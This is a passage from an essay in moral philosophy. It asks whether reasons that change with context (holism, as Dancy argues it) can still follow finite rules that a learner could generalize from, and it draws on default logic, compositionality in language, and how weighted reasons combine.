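Cullity replies that a reason must be able to motivate a rational person who knew the facts. She must therefore be able to cite it when explaining her action to herself, and explanations leave out what is normal. Suppose the trees beside a vineyard never flower before the harvest. Early flowers might have kept the birds off the grapes, but that doesn't make the lack of flowers part of the explanation of why the birds ate the grapes. Similarly, suppose a person goes to the pub because she would enjoy it. She may have had no reason to go if her enjoyment were sadistic, but it doesn't follow that "non-sadistically" is part of her reason.

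Dancy's own answer is that complete reasons can keep getting longer. Once the atomist has added that the promise was freely made and that its content was moral, someone may find another exception, and the atomist must add another clause. Even if this process ends, Dancy thinks the result only guarantees that it contains a reason. It is not itself a reason, because most of its clauses do not count in favour of anything. He sees no need for reasons to come with such a guarantee.

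Dancy also worries that the list of clauses will grow to include nearly every fact about the action. In *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons*, Berker replies that it is hard to think of more than three or four enablers for any of Dancy's cases. He adds that Dancy is wrong to suppose these atomists are joining a reason to a separate condition, because they never agreed that the two were separate.

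Dancy and Cullity seem to have the stronger argument on the narrow question of what counts in favour of an action, but this makes little difference to a learner. As Cullity points out, the two sides can agree entirely about when a person has a reason and disagree only about what the reason is. Whether the threat disables a reason or removes part of one, a learner who has seen only freely made promises will probably misjudge Ann's promise, because those examples don't show that threats matter.

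The size of complete reasons matters because a learner needs parts that recur, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the worry that large complexes of facts seldom do. How serious the worry is depends on how many conditions there are and how often they hold. Suppose that each condition on a promise holds 95% of the time, independently of the others. With four conditions, the complete reason is present in about 81% of promises, so a learner would meet it often. With a hundred, it is present in about 0.6%. Berker's estimate is encouraging, although there may be more conditions than philosophers can think of.

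Crisp keeps reasons constant in another way, by describing them in terms of virtues and vices. Enjoyable acts are sometimes prudent and sometimes cruel. Lies are usually dishonest, but some are not. According to Crisp, the ultimate reasons are prudence, cruelty and dishonesty, and these always count the same way. Dancy denies even this. He says that it might be considerate to wipe the sweat from a torturer's brow, but that this is no reason to do it.

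Whoever is right about the torturer, Crisp concedes most of what premise 3 needs. Tsu notes that several leading atomists, including Crisp and Hooker, accept holism about non-moral facts and claim only that considerations such as cruelty and honesty always count the same way. A learner would still have to work out which enjoyable acts are cruel. But it might help that cruelty recurs in many otherwise different cases. If it always counts against an act, learning to recognise it in easy cases would be very useful in hard ones.

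### Do other reasons behave the same way?

Dancy also argues for holism by pointing to reasons outside morality. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue. A metaphor that improves one poem may spoil another. If an action is illegal, that is usually a reason not to do it, but for someone protesting against an unjust law, it may be a reason to do it. In *Ethics without principles* (2004), Dancy claims that moral reasons work the same way. He also doubts that anyone can say which reasons are the moral ones, which makes it harder to believe that moral reasons are special.

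This argument is weaker than the examples from ethics. Some philosophers would say that the drug gives you an additional reason, which outweighs the evidence of your eyes without cancelling it. Others would say that how things look was never the basic reason for your belief. Berker adds in his handout that the drug case may not be typical. It is much less obvious that whatever reason you have to believe that 1 + 2 = 3, or that you exist, could be reversed in the same way. And even if all reasons for belief were holistic, some moral reasons might not be.

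### Between holism and atomism

Ross's view is atomist about direction but not about weight. He thought that how much a promise counts depends on the circumstances, and that no general rules determine this. Dancy tries to show that even the direction can change. Suppose you promise not to keep your next three promises, and then promise a neighbour that you will feed her cat. It is at least unclear whether the promise to your neighbour gives you the usual reason to feed it.

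Ross's followers can deal with some other examples by distinguishing basic duties from derived ones. In one of Dancy's examples, his son Hugh is expecting to see him in London. Hugh's expectation sometimes gives Dancy a reason to go and sometimes doesn't. On Ross's view, it does only when it is connected to a basic duty, such as the duty to keep a promise, and the basic duty does not vary.

Changes in weight can mislead a learner even if no reason ever changes direction. Suppose a promise to meet a friend counts 3 in favour of going, and a colleague's need for help counts 2 in favour of staying. If circumstances raise the weight of the colleague's need to 5, the right action changes, although each reason still favours the same action as before. A learner could know the direction of every reason and still misjudge many cases where reasons conflict. A version of premise 3 therefore survives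 if Ross is right.

The evidence for changes in weight is also better. Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, reports that even holists now reject many of the earliest examples, and that there is growing agreement that partiality towards people close to us is a better example. For example, a man can save either his wife or two strangers. If her well-being weighed the same as anyone else's, he would have twice as much reason to save the strangers, yet it seems permissible for him to save her.

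One explanation is that the marriage is a separate reason. Tucker suggests that the man might then reason that he ought to save the strangers if he stood to lose only his wife, but that he would lose his marriage too. Tucker finds this comically awkward. It is more natural to say that her death matters more to him because she is his wife, which makes the marriage an intensifier of the reason to save her. Tucker does not claim to have ruled out every alternative. However, he counts any change in a reason's weight as holism, and the reason to save the wife never changes direction or disappears, so Ross could accept everything in the example.

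Cullity defends "weak particularism" about reasons, on which some features count for an action in some cases and against it in others, while other features always count the same way. Enjoyment varies, but making other people suffer for your own enjoyment always counts against an action. Cullity argues that even if an evil man must suffer for the world to be saved, it would be wrong to make him suffer for fun. One can find more features that never vary, such as stealing for enjoyment, by starting with a feature that does vary, looking at a class of cases in which it gives no reason, and describing those cases more fully.

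Cullity calls features such as enjoyment *presumptive reasons*, meaning that they are reasons unless something undermines them. On his account, we have presumptive reasons to help people and not to coerce them, and enjoyment stops being a reason when it is enjoyment of harming or coercing people. Likewise, there is no reason not to lie to a murderer looking for his victim, because the murderer's purpose is evil. If this account is right, a learner who knows the ordinary reasons also knows much of what can undermine them.

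Dancy himself concedes that a "privileged few" reasons may never vary, probably including the intentional infliction of undeserved pain. This comes close to giving up the universal claim that any reason can change, although his example is not purely non-moral, because "undeserved" is a moral term. Crisp avoids this problem in *Ethics without reasons?* (2007), where he argues that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an action. It is hard to think of a convincing counterexample. Dancy can reply that such reasons are constant because of what they are about, and not because the nature of reasons requires it. That may well be true, but it is a more modest position than the universal claim.

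Some particularists hold that almost anything can be a reason in the right setting, even the colour of a shoelace. Pain then seems no more closely connected to wrongness than shoelace colour is. To avoid this result, Dancy and others say that some features are *default reasons*. These "arrive switched on", as Dancy puts it, though circumstances can switch them off. Other features become reasons only when something switches them on.

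In *Turning on Default Reasons*, McKeever and Ridge (2007) object that this distinction marks no real difference. Suppose that pleasure gives a reason unless it is sadistic. We could call sadism a disabler, so that pleasure gives a reason by default, or call the absence of sadism an enabler, so that pleasure gives a reason only when the enabler is present. The two descriptions seem equivalent. McKeever and Ridge think a more modest notion of a default is workable, on which pain is a default reason against an action because it nearly always counts against actions and everyone knows that it does.

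On that reading, defaults depend on which situations arise. McKeever and Ridge imagine a world of crab-like people whose shells are so hard that little hurts them except the strain of athletic competition. If pain that is part of an athletic achievement counts in favour of an action, then most pain in that world counts in favour. The moral truths there could be the same as ours, but a learner who knew only the crab people's lives would expect pain to count in favour of an action, whereas we expect it to count against.

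### What can happen and what usually happens

Holism is true of a feature if there is at least one possible case in which the feature changes its role, even if that case never occurs. But a learner needs to know how often features change roles in the cases it will face, and whether it can tell when they do.

A low overall rate of exceptions can hide a high rate in hard cases. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 cases involving promises are easy and 100 are hard, and that the promise gives no reason in 1% of the easy cases and 40% of the hard ones. A learner who assumed that promises always count would be right about the promise in 951 of the 1,000 cases, but in only 60 of the 100 hard ones. These numbers are invented, and the philosophical examples don't provide real ones.

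Frequent changes in how a reason counts do little harm to generalization if easy cases show what the changes depend on. A digit's value changes with its position, for example, but pupils can learn how from small numbers. In an easy moral case, a man who signs away his house at gunpoint has no duty to hand it over, which teaches that threats can cancel a promise. That lesson may help with a harder case, in which a worker promises to keep quiet about a safety problem after her manager hints that she could lose her job. It won't settle whether the hint amounts to a threat, but it gives the learner a reason to ask.

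The standard examples of holism are easy cases. Philosophers chose them to convince readers, so they involve conditions that most people recognise at once, such as theft, threats and cruelty. A learner trained on easy cases could therefore see many reasons whose roles change, along with the conditions that change them. The examples don't show whether the same conditions matter in hard cases, or whether hard cases are hard partly because they depend on conditions that easy cases never contain.

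## Can reasons that change with context still follow a finite rule?

Holism is compatible with a finite rule for reasons, because a short rule can fully describe how a feature's role changes from case to case, as often happens in mathematics. Premise 4 therefore also needs the claim that no finite rule describes when features change their roles. Some particularists believe this, but nobody has established it.

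### Changing roles in algebra and in Kant

The number 2 is less than 5. Multiplying both by 3 gives 6 and 15, and the first number is still smaller. Multiplying both by −3 gives −6 and −15, and the first is now larger. Multiplying both by 0 makes them equal. Holists think that a reason can likewise keep its direction, reverse it or lose its force when the context changes. Yet in the arithmetic, one rule covers every case: a positive multiplier keeps the order, a negative one reverses it, and zero removes it.

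The rule needs care when the sign of the multiplier is unknown. To solve 1/(*x* − 3) < 2, a pupil can multiply both sides by *x* − 3. If *x* is greater than 3, the multiplier is positive, so 1 < 2(*x* − 3), and *x* must be greater than 3.5. If *x* is less than 3, the multiplier is negative, so the inequality becomes 1 > 2(*x* − 3), which is true of every such *x*. A pupil who has practised only with positive multipliers will find the solutions above 3.5 and miss those below 3. She has learnt too little about when the order reverses, even though one rule covers both cases.

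Schroeder (2007), in *a matter of principle*, argues that for any feature, an exceptionless generalization could sort all possible cases into those where the feature is a reason for an action, those where it is no reason, and those where it is a reason against. If more than one of these groups contains cases, the feature's role varies in the way holists describe, but the generalization might still be quite simple.

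Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge base their reply to particularism on this point, and they argue that some of the best-known generalists were already holists. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they give the example of Kant, whose basic moral principle, the *categorical imperative*, requires people to act only on policies they could will everyone to follow. As McKeever and Ridge read him, the fact that an action would make someone happy counts in its favour when the action is consistent with this principle, and otherwise doesn't count at all.

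Suppose one man could make his sister happy by cooking her dinner, and another could make his sister happy with money he borrows on a false promise to repay. Kant condemned such promises because nobody would believe them if everyone made them. So for Kant, the sister's happiness is a reason to cook the dinner but no reason to take the loan. A reason can therefore change with context even in a theory as committed to principles as Kant's.

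A learner would find Kant's rule much harder to use than the rule for inequalities. It is usually easy to tell whether a number is negative, but philosophers have long disagreed about what the categorical imperative permits. The example shows that a theory based on principles can also be holistic, but not that anyone could apply the theory without moral judgment.

### Are such principles accidents?

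Dancy now grants that holism and principles are logically consistent. But he replies that if holism is true, any principles that fit the behaviour of reasons would be "cosmic accidents". Nothing about reasons would require them to follow a pattern, so it would be odd for moral philosophers to spend their time looking for one.

This matters for learning because accidental patterns are poor guides to new cases. If the first six passengers to board a bus are left-handed, that is little reason to expect the seventh to be. The rule for inequalities follows from what multiplication is, so a pupil can rely on it for numbers she has never seen. Väyrynen (2023), in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, similarly requires moral principles to be more than accidental patterns. If "It is wrong to harm others" were only a summary of past harms, it would not imply that a new harm would be wrong. A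 rule that fitted easy moral cases by accident would give us no reason to expect it to fit hard ones.

McKeever and Ridge answer that whether a principle is accidental depends on why it is true, not on whether it lets reasons vary. Suppose that being good is the same thing as being a pleasure that isn't malicious, just as being water is the same thing as being H₂O. Pleasure would then make some things good and not others, as holists believe, but the principle would not be accidental, because it would state what goodness is.

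Few philosophers would accept that account of goodness, but the answer works as long as the account is possible. To show that moral principles would be accidents, Dancy would have to show that nothing explains the pattern in reasons, and he can't show this from holism alone.

Schroeder suspects that Dancy's real target is the assumption that nothing can be a reason unless something is a reason in its own right, whatever the circumstances. Many philosophers have assumed this, including Ross about his basic duties. Holism is a good argument against the assumption, but a theory can reject it and still be completely general. Schroeder's example is the view that actions are wrong only because God has forbidden them. On that view, no kind of action is wrong in itself, not even disobeying God, but one principle still explains why any wrong action is wrong.

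### The stolen book in default logic

The philosopher John Horty has worked out in detail how reasons could vary under fixed rules. He uses *default logic*, a system for reasoning with rules that hold unless something interferes. In the standard example, we know only that Tweety is a bird, so we conclude that she can fly. If we then learn that she is a penguin, the stronger rule that penguins don't fly defeats the rule about birds, and we withdraw our conclusion. In ordinary deductive logic, by contrast, whatever follows from some information still follows when we add more.

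In *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, Horty writes a default rule as *X* → *Y*. When *X* is true, it triggers the default and is a reason for *Y*. If a stronger default defeats this one, *X* is still a reason for *Y*, but it is outweighed. To represent reasons that disappear, Horty adds Out(*δ*), which excludes the default *δ*. Nothing can trigger an excluded default, so it provides no reason even when its condition is true.

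Dancy's case of the stolen book needs two defaults:

- *δ*₁: she borrowed the book from her friend → she returns it to him
- *δ*₂: he stole it from a library → Out(*δ*₁)

If the friend owned the book, only *δ*₁ applies, and the borrowing is a reason to return it to him. If he stole it, *δ*₂ excludes *δ*₁, and the borrowing is no reason at all, as Dancy thinks. Now suppose that the friend has since confessed, and the library has told him to keep the book. The borrowing seems to matter again, so the theft rule needs an exception of its own:

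- *δ*₃: the library has let him keep it → Out(*δ*₂)

| Facts | Defaults in force | Is the borrowing a reason to return the book to the friend? |
|---|---|---|
| She borrowed it | *δ*₁ | Yes |
| She borrowed it; he stole it | *δ*₂ | No |
| She borrowed it; he stole it; the library let him keep it | *δ*₁ and *δ*₃ | Yes |

Horty has an exact test for which defaults are in force. Roughly, a set of defaults passes if it contains all the defaults that the facts trigger, except those that the set excludes, contradicts or defeats. When all three facts hold, the set containing *δ*₁ and *δ*₃ passes, because *δ*₃ excludes *δ*₂, which leaves nothing to exclude *δ*₁. The set containing *δ*₂ and *δ*₃ fails, because *δ*₃ excludes *δ*₂.

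This system is holistic, since the borrowing is a reason in some cases and not in others. It is also fully codified, since three rules and one test settle every combination of the three facts. The advantage of rules over a list of cases grows quickly with the number of conditions. Twenty conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 1,048,576 ways, but if each condition needs only one rule, a learner has about twenty rules to master.

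The logic can express the atomist's reply equally well, so it doesn't show that Dancy is right about the book. If we replace *δ*₂ with a stronger default on which the theft is a reason to take the book to the library, the borrowing is outweighed instead of excluded.

Some philosophers, including Dancy, treat disabling as an extreme case of attenuation, in which a reason's weight falls to zero. If they are right, a learner might need to track only weights. Horty once modelled exclusion in a similar way, as a priority too low to count, but he gives an example that is a problem for this approach. A captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders him not to, and a colonel orders him to ignore the major. If the major's order now ranks too low to count, the captain's order should not count either, because captains rank below majors. But the soldier should clearly obey the captain. A rule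 for reasons therefore seems to need a record of what cancels what, as well as how much each reason weighs.

In *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), Horty applies this approach to Dancy's argument for particularism. Schroeder thinks it also explains why reasons seem so irregular. When we call the borrowing a reason, we are describing the combined effect of all the defaults that bear on it. The defaults never change, but one new fact can make that description false, just as one black swan makes it false that all swans are white. According to Schroeder, Horty's model can also represent enablers, intensifiers and attenuators, so it covers every kind of condition that Dancy distinguishes.

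However, someone had to write the three defaults. Horty's logic shows that reasons can vary under a finite set of rules, but it doesn't show that the actual conditions on moral reasons would fit into such a set.

### Principles that leave room for judgment

Several philosophers accept that moral principles have exceptions but don't try to list them. A rule that listed the conditions on promises, such as the absence of fraud and the promiser's sanity, would face the same problem Dancy raised for complete reasons, which is that someone may find another exception. The philosophers' proposals differ in how much a person must work out for herself. Väyrynen (2006), in *Moral Generalism*, grants holism for the sake of argument and tries to explain it within a generalist theory.

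Väyrynen prefers what he calls a *hedged* principle. Roughly, a promise gives a reason to keep it as long as the case contains whatever makes promises give reasons. If we can say why promises matter, this tells us more than that promises count except when they don't. For example, if they matter because they let people rely on commitments that others have freely made, then a promise made at gunpoint is an exception. So is one made under hypnosis, even if nobody thought of hypnosis when stating the principle.

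Richard Holton's moral principles include the clause "that's it". One is that if an action is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong. The clause means that no other principle supersedes this one, given the facts. Suppose that a woman lies to the police of a dictatorship to protect a refugee. A further principle then applies, that if a lie protects an innocent person, and that's it, then it is right. If the refugee is on his way to bomb a railway station, another principle supersedes that one. Each principle is true without exception, because it doesn't apply when another supersedes it.

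Mark Lance and Margaret Little defend generalizations, such as "lying is wrong", that hold under *privileged* conditions, and they think a person needs skill to tell whether she is in those conditions. Hicks (2014) describes these as generalizations that have exceptions but can still explain things. Lance and Little compare them to "Tigers have stripes", which is true even though some tigers are born without any. Ravi Thakral develops this comparison by noting that such sentences differ greatly in how many exceptions they tolerate. "Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" is true although most mosquitoes don't, whereas "In chess, bishops move diagonally" has no exceptions. Moral principles might vary as much, so that the one against stealing has many exceptions and the one against torturing babies for fun has none.

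The proposals differ in how they handle the card game Cheat, in which players put cards face down and may lie about what they are. Nobody thinks these lies are wrong. Horty's system gets this result only if someone has already written a rule that excludes the default against lying when the players of a game have agreed to allow lies. Applying that rule then takes no further moral judgment. On Väyrynen's account, we have to judge whether lies in Cheat have what makes other lies wrong, such as a betrayal of trust. On Holton's, we have to find another moral principle that supersedes the one about lying, and it is not obvious what that would be. Lance and Little need no such principle, because they can hold that the rule against lying has lost its point in a game like this.

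Lance and Little therefore leave the most to judgment. A learner also cannot find the privileged conditions by counting cases. Väyrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, argues that being normal in the relevant sense is different from being common. In a country where most promises were made at gunpoint, freely made promises could still be the normal ones.

Even an exceptionless rule takes some judgment to apply. Väyrynen's handbook chapter cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It is unclear whether a statue of a Jeep on a war memorial counts as a vehicle. The difficulty is in what "vehicle" means, and no list of exceptions would remove every difficulty of this kind.

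Leaving something to judgment also doesn't show that it follows no rule. The skill of recognising privileged conditions might depend on further principles that a person follows but can't state. If so, Lance and Little have described a finite rule that nobody has yet written down. Otherwise, premise 4 may be true of some reasons.

### How language copes with context

Language is probably the closest parallel to morality as holists see it. Words contribute differently to meaning in different contexts, yet speakers can understand long sentences that nobody has used before. Most readers will never have seen the sentence "My dentist has taught forty penguins to queue for the bus", but they know at once what would make it true.

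Linguists usually explain this ability by the *principle of compositionality*. In *The Principle of Semantic Compositionality*, Pelletier states it this way: the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. "The dog bit the postman" and "The postman bit the dog" differ in meaning because the same parts are combined differently. Pelletier notes that the principle is vague about what meanings are and what counts as a part. But it is clear enough to explain how someone who knows a few thousand words can understand any number of sentences.

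This explanation can still hold when context matters. The word "I" refers to Ann when Ann is speaking and to Ben when Ben is, but its *standing meaning*, that it refers to whoever is speaking, stays the same. In the notation introduced earlier, *v*("I", *K*) is the speaker in *K*. The philosopher Daniel Whiting discusses a less straightforward case in *Particularly General and Generally Particular* (2010). A height of two metres may be a reason to call a twelve-year-old tall but no reason to call a professional basketball player tall. One way to handle this is to take "tall" to mean taller than is usual for some group that the context supplies. Some philosophers of language treat "It is raining" similarly, as containing an unspoken slot for a place.

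Dancy extends his particularism from reasons to meanings. In *Defending Semantic Generalism* (2007), Whiting explains Dancy's view by distinguishing two forms of compositionality. The weak form, which Dancy accepts as trivial, says that the meaning of a sentence depends on what its parts mean in that context and how they combine. The strong form, which he rejects, adds that each part would contribute the same thing to any other sentence in any other context. For Dancy, knowing a word means having a practical command of the range of contributions it can make and being able to tell which one it is making now. He thinks this range is open-ended, so no finite statement could capture it.

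One of Dancy's arguments is that speakers keep extending words to situations that no rule anticipated. The rule that "bachelor" applies to unmarried adult men seems as clear as any. But it would be odd to call the Pope a bachelor, and competent speakers notice this without consulting a rule. Whiting replies that the example may only show that this rule needs improvement. Perhaps "bachelor" applies to unmarried adult men who are eligible to marry. To show that no rule would work, Dancy would have to show that every improvement must fail, and a list of failed attempts can't establish that.

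Dancy also argues that whether a rule's conditions hold depends on context. If a stool is a piece of furniture without a back, designed for sitting on, then whether a log that someone rolls up to a campfire and sits on is a stool depends on two questions. One is whether something people use for one evening can be furniture, and the other is whether rolling it into place counts as designing it. The answers may depend on further features of the situation, and so on without end. Whiting accepts this but denies that it counts against the rule. The rule for "stool" links the word to certain conditions, and it was never meant to settle whether they hold in every case. Similarly, doubt about whether Hart's ban on vehicles applies to the Jeep doesn't show that the park has no rule.

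Bergqvist (2009), in *Semantic Particularism and Linguistic Competence*, defends Dancy by denying that words have any fixed core of meaning apart from their use in particular contexts. In her view, a dictionary records how people have used a word so far, which shapes what speakers expect but doesn't determine how they may use it next. Competent speakers have what she calls *projective understanding*, the ability to recognise a reasonable new use of a word. Her example is Wittgenstein's use of "substance" in the *Tractatus*, which differs from every earlier philosopher's use but has clear connections with them. She finds it implausible that Wittgenstein was either misusing the word or quietly revising its rule. She thinks it more natural to say that the word kept its usual meaning while also having a special one in the book.

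Bergqvist also sets out the argument from open-endedness. An open-ended range has no limit, so it has no definite number of members, and a finite list can't specify it in full. This is a good argument against lists but not against rules. The even numbers have no limit either, yet "divisible by two" specifies all of them. Dancy and Bergqvist need the stronger claim that a word's possible uses follow no rule, and the lack of a limit on those uses doesn't support it.

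In his 2010 answer to Bergqvist, Whiting concedes that words with the same meaning can be used to say different things in different conversations. Suppose David tells Kelly that there is milk in the fridge, and she finds only a few drops on a shelf. What he told her was false if she had asked whether there was enough for her cereal, but true if she had asked whether the fridge was clean. For Whiting, rules of meaning limit what a speaker can say with a sentence, and context determines the rest. He doesn't claim that a rule governs everything context contributes. Bergqvist sides with Charles Travis, a philosopher of language who denies that one could predict what a sentence will express from any set of contextual factors.

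The parallel with language counts against premise 4 whether Whiting or Travis is right. If Whiting is right, words have stable meanings that combine to produce new sentences, even though what each word contributes changes with context. If Travis is right, no finite rule determines what people say, but people still understand sentences they have never heard.

The parallel between language and morality has limits. Speakers collectively settle what their words mean, so a use that everyone finds natural can hardly be a mistake. Moral judgments can be mistaken even when everyone finds them natural, as the once widespread acceptance of slavery shows. Children also have to learn language from fairly simple sentences, so a language they couldn't learn this way would not survive for long. Unless morality is also a human creation, nothing comparable would keep moral truths simple enough to learn. Kelly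 can also ask David what he meant, but nobody can settle a contested moral question just by asking.

### What would break composition

In a weak sense, reasons always follow a rule. Nearly all philosophers accept that two cases can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way. In principle, then, a complete table could describe every possible case in full and record the role of each feature in it. The table would have no exceptions, but generalists and particularists agree that it would not be a moral principle. Väyrynen points out in a handbook chapter that such descriptions would include facts that make no moral difference, such as whether an action took place east of Hollywood. The table would also be useless to a learner, because she couldn't infer anything about one row from another. Composition requires a much shorter rule that still gives the right answer in cases she hasn't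 studied.

Reasons that change with context can follow a finite rule even if the exceptions never end. In an example of Horty's, an object looks red to someone who has taken a drug that makes everything look red, so its looking red is no evidence that it is red. If she has also taken an antidote, its looking red is evidence again. We can add a third drug that blocks the antidote, a fourth that blocks the third, and so on. No finite list could contain every exception, but one short rule covers them all: if she has taken the first *n* drugs, the object's looking red is evidence that it is red when *n* is even, but not when *n* is odd.

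Composition would fail if the exceptions were endless and followed no such pattern. Holton thinks morality is something like this. He holds that every moral truth has a principle that explains it, but that no finite set of principles explains them all. Someone who had mastered a thousand of these principles might find that the next case needed one she couldn't work out from the rest. Dancy's open-ended ranges would have the same effect if he is right that nobody could state a rule for them.

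Neither view follows from holism. McKeever and Ridge observe that the combination of holism and particularism, rather than holism alone, suggests that an enormous range of facts could be reasons. The argument from holism to premise 4 therefore relies on part of what particularists are trying to prove.

McKeever and Ridge also argue that the conditions must be finite in number. They reason that a person with practical wisdom who has the facts can judge correctly in circumstances that are new to her, and that she could not do this unless there were fairly few possible reasons to check for and fairly few conditions that could defeat them. Schroeder replies that people can know some moral truths even if no one can judge correctly in every new situation. He also notes that McKeever and Ridge accept that almost anything can be evidence for almost anything else, and that almost anything can undermine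 that evidence. People still know a great deal about the world, so it isn't clear why moral knowledge should need a short list of reasons and defeating conditions.

Schroeder's objections weaken the argument that the conditions are finite, but they give no reason to think that the conditions are endless and patternless. Our failure to write the rule down gives no such reason either, since most speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to say which rule it breaks, and could do so long before linguists described the rules. Berker's estimate of three or four enablers per example suggests that the known conditions are manageable, but it covers only clear cases, so it is weak evidence about cases on which informed people disagree.

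The answer may also differ from one reason to another. A short rule might fully describe when a promise binds, while no finite rule describes what loyalty to an old friend requires. Skill with promises could then carry over from easy cases to hard ones, even if skill with loyalty did not.

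## How do several reasons combine into one verdict?

Most moral decisions involve several reasons, so someone who knows what the reasons are still has to work out what they support together. Premise 4 would be true if no finite rule covered this step. Addition is the simplest rule, and it seems to fail in some moral cases, but other finite rules could take its place. Dancy and some other particularists deny that any finite rule would work. Berker argues that this denial, combined with holism, leaves them unable to explain what a reason is. One can coherently deny that a finite rule combines reasons without relying on holism.

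### Adding up reasons

Berker divides the usual picture of moral reasons into three levels. Actions have non-moral features, these features give rise to reasons for and against the actions, and the reasons determine which actions are right. Holism is about how features give rise to reasons. The combinatorial function, which maps reasons to verdicts, is a separate matter, so a holist could think that reasons combine very simply.

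Shelly Kagan (1992), in *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, gives the example of someone who can save a drowning person only by stealing a boat. Let *r*₁ be the weight of the reason to save a life, say 10, and let *r*₂ be the weight of the reason not to steal, say −3. On the additive rule, the total case for taking the boat is

*t* = *r*₁ + *r*₂ = 10 − 3 = 7.

If leaving the boat alone has a total of 0, taking it is right. If the drowning person is the rescuer's wife, that might be another reason, worth 5, and the total for taking the boat would rise from 7 to 12.

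Totals alone don't determine which actions are right. Suppose three actions have totals of 12, 11 and 2. Only the first is right if an action must have the highest total to be right, but the first two are both right if a total of at least 10 is enough. The combinatorial function therefore also has to include a rule for deciding which actions are right given their totals.

A verdict can be the sum of the reasons' weights and still depend heavily on judgment. Ross left the weight of each duty to judgment, and Berker reads him as then adding up those weights.

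### Changing one factor at a time

Moral philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. James Rachels used this method to compare killing with letting die. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Smith's behaviour seems no worse than Jones's. Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, and that when a killing is worse, some other factor must explain why.

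Kagan (1988) argued in *The additive fallacy* that such arguments assume each factor adds a fixed amount to the total. On that assumption, replacing a letting die with a killing must make the same difference in every case, so if it makes no difference in the bathroom, it makes none in a hospital. But if factors combine in some other way, the difference could depend on the case's other features.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes two of Kagan's objections to this assumption. The first is that a different pair of cases can support the opposite conclusion. For example, a driver hurrying to save five people might run over a man lying in the road in one case, and drive past a man bleeding to death beside it in the other. Running the man over seems far worse. If one pair of cases were enough to settle the matter, killing would be both worse than letting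 die and no worse. Kagan also asks why factors should add up instead of multiplying or combining in some other way.

Multiplication seems to fit self-defence better than addition does. Suppose that killing someone ordinarily counts 100 against an action, and letting someone die counts 40 against it. A woman is fleeing from a man who is trying to murder her. In one version she pushes him off a cliff, and in another he slips and she doesn't pull him up. If self-defence added 100 in favour of her action, killing him would total 0 and letting him die would total 60 in favour, so killing him would still be worse by 60. But many people think neither is worse than the other, which is the result if self-defence instead multiplies both weights by zero.

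A defender of addition could reply that an attacker loses his right not to be killed, so killing him no longer counts against acting in self-defence. The reasons would still add up, but the weight of the killing would change from −100 to 0, as holists think weights can change. The same verdicts therefore fit either a multiplying rule with constant weights or an additive rule with changing weights. Both descriptions are finite, and a learner could use either to predict what is permissible in self-defence.

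### Parts and wholes

Campbell Brown's *The Composition of Reasons* (2013) explains why such choices of description are possible. Suppose you are choosing between whisky, which would make you happy, and water, which is healthy and cheap. Happiness may outweigh either health or cheapness alone, but not both together. Brown proposes that the two reasons for drinking water are parts of a larger reason, and that their combined weight is the weight of this larger reason. It need not be the sum of their separate weights.

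Dancy objects to the idea that an overall case for an action is itself a reason. If it were, we would have to weigh it alongside the original reasons, which would produce a new overall reason to weigh, and so on forever. Brown replies that combining a whole with its own parts adds nothing new. For example, after adding up the weights of all a computer's parts, we don't need to add the weight of the computer.

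Brown's main argument against simple addition also uses drinks. Say that your reasons for choosing various drinks have these weights:

| Drink | Weight |
|---|---|
| Milk | 1 |
| Black coffee | 5 |
| Neat whisky | 5 |
| Coffee with milk | 7 |
| Whisky with milk | 2 |

A person can sensibly like milk in coffee but not in whisky, so weights do not simply add up. If they did, milk would improve both drinks equally.

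We can measure what the milk contributes in two ways. Its weight in isolation is 1, whatever else is in the glass. Its marginal weight, the difference it makes when added, is 7 − 5 = 2 in coffee and 2 − 5 = −3 in whisky. Atomism about reasons is true if we measure them in isolation, because their weights never change, but if we measure them by the difference they make, their weights and even their directions change, as holists say. Brown thinks either way of talking is acceptable as long as nobody assumes the two measurements must agree. Whichever we use, the list of drinks and the right choice among them stay the same.

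Brown concludes that whole reasons, meaning complete cases for or against an option, are more fundamental than the simple reasons within them. Two people who agree about the weight of every whole will always agree about what to do, even if they assign different weights to the parts. Brown sees no practical purpose in disagreeing about the parts. He calls this view Wholism, but it is distinct from holism about reasons, because an atomist could accept it by measuring each reason in isolation and denying that the weights combine by addition.

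Brown's argument shows that whole combinations of features settle what to do, but it leaves open whether the weights of these wholes follow a pattern. If they follow one that can be learnt, a learner doesn't need experience of every combination. In the drinks example, milk adds 2 to coffee and takes 3 away from whisky, and someone who has learnt this can judge a milky coffee in a new cup. Composition would fail only if the weights of the wholes had no pattern short enough to learn.

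Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, goes further and argues that the right choice of parts can make almost any set of values additive. He borrows an example based on Kant, in which happiness makes things better if the happy person is virtuous and worse if she is vicious. Suppose the value is 6 when she is virtuous and happy, 4 when she is virtuous and unhappy, 2 when she is vicious and unhappy, and 0 when she is vicious and happy. If happiness and virtue were the parts, the values would not be additive, because happiness adds 2 for a virtuous person and subtracts 2 for a vicious one.

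Brown's parts are much stranger. Each is the bare fact that one of the four combinations does not hold. His formula gives these facts the following values:

| Fact | Value |
|---|---|
| She is not both virtuous and happy | −2 |
| She is not both virtuous and unhappy | 0 |
| She is not both vicious and unhappy | 2 |
| She is not both vicious and happy | 4 |

If a woman is virtuous and happy, the last three facts hold, and their values add up to 6. If she is vicious and happy, the first three hold, and the total is 0. The other two combinations work the same way.

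We calculated the values of these parts from the values of the wholes, so nobody could use them to evaluate a new combination. Brown says that additivity of this kind explains nothing. He thinks the additivity claim matters more for things whose parts can exist alone, and that it is implausible for them. For example, a painting may be good because its two halves contrast, although neither half contains the contrast. So even if values can be made to add up, that is no evidence that a learner could work out the value of a whole from parts she already understands.

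### Finite rules that are not additive

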